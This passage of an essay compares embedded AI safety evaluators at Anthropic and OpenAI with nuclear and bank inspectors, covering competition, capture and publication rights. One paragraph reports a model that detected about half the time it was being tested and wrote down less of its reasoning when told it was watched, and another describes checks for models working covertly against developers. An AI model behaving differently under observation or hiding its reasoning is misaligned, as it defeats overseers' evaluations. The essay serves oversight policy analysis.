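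Competition is a bigger obstacle. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that a developer holding back for even a week risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. She points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI and Anthropic can each gain from releasing a model sooner, whereas a nuclear company gained nothing from another plant's poor safety.

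Developers share some of the nuclear industry's sense of common danger. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours of his call for the industry to slow down. But no law makes Anthropic pay for an accident at OpenAI. A moderate accident there might help Anthropic by sending it worried customers, whereas a disaster could bring restrictions on every developer. Developers therefore have a stronger shared interest in preventing disasters than in fixing each other's ordinary faults.

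Offshore oil drilling is a useful comparison because the companies compete directly. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute like INPO. It warned that oil companies would worry about revealing secrets to competitors, and said the institute should be separate from the industry's lobby group. The industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but put it inside that lobby group. AI developers could easily make the same choice if they designed a professional body alone.

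A regulator's legal power matters even when inspectors rarely use it, as INPO's reliance on the NRC shows. The American accord on AI is voluntary, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that developers and their business partners were writing the rules. Anthropic has proposed requiring large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says the proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that a company could not choose a lenient one.

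The government might also do more of the testing itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American systems of inspection and audit, including those for aircraft and for cyber security at nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. All four conditions apply to advanced AI. Stein and colleagues therefore recommended that public bodies take part directly in tests that need deep access to a model, and estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. The study described how these systems divide the work but did not assess which work best, so it supports the recommendation only indirectly.

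AI testers are also less sure than nuclear or bank inspectors what good work looks like. INPO's evaluators could compare a plant's procedures with those of dozens of similar reactors and count emergency shutdowns. Bank examiners eventually see which loans go bad. AI testers have begun with standards for test conditions and reporting. METR contributed to one of these, STREAM, which covers what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous. It has concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. A report can meet such a standard even if the test was badly designed.

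AI testers also have a problem that reactor inspectors don't, because a model may behave differently when it is being watched. Rodriguez writes that OpenAI's Astra detected around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Until testers can account for this, an accredited course like INPO's might teach everyone the same mistaken method, much as engineers shared the belief about dry acid. It would be safer to accredit the parts of the job that people already understand, such as keeping records and reporting conflicts of interest.

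### Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners

When Anthropic announced METR's placement, it compared it to that of the resident examiners whom regulators put inside the largest banks to find risks before they reach the public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The daily work is similar, since both kinds of inspector have desks in the building, read internal documents and can ask staff to explain them.

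Bank examiners have much more authority than METR. The government sends them whether or not the bank wants them, and people who lie to them can go to prison. Anthropic invited METR and can decline to renew the arrangement. If an examiner finds a serious weakness, the regulator can order the bank to fix it or can restrict the bank's growth. METR can only tell Anthropic and, within the agreed limits on redaction, the public.

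That makes Beim's findings more worrying for AI. Bank examiners had a legal right to information, yet still felt they needed to stay on good terms with bankers to get it. METR's evaluators have no such right, so they have more reason to be agreeable. A 2004 law also bars senior examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator, whereas no law stops an embedded evaluator from accepting a job at Anthropic.

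Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, argued in Global Security Mag that the comparison with bank examiners counts against the company, because large banks have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of practice. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 examiners from two agencies worked at JPMorgan. But the bank had around 260,000 employees, or roughly 2,400 for each examiner. At that ratio, six evaluators would cover a company of about 14,000. None of the 110 worked in the office that lost the US$6 billion, so having many examiners did not guarantee good coverage either. Krell's point about experience is stronger, because bank examiners have manuals, training and records of past failures that embedded evaluators are still creating.

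METR has one clear advantage over bank examiners because it can publish. American law keeps most bank examinations secret, so an examiner whose superiors reject a finding has almost no lawful way to tell the public. Segarra's complaints became widely known only because of her recordings. METR's right to publish makes cultural capture easier to spot, although publicity will not force a developer to change if customers and governments ignore it.

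OpenAI's arrangement is further from the banking model. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised. Apollo will have six people, possibly 30% to 40% of its staff by the January estimate, inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

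Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A bank examiner who hears about a problem in conversation can demand the records that would prove it, but Apollo may have to leave such a problem out of its report. Four months is also too short for much friendship to develop, or for evaluators to learn a large company's systems well.

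The horizontal review may be the most useful practice to copy from banking. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and could ask the same questions about monitoring at each company, then give the evidence to reviewers who work at neither. Those reviewers could notice if one team had become unusually forgiving. The developers would have to agree to share the evidence outside their companies, whereas the Federal Reserve did not need the banks' permission to compare them.
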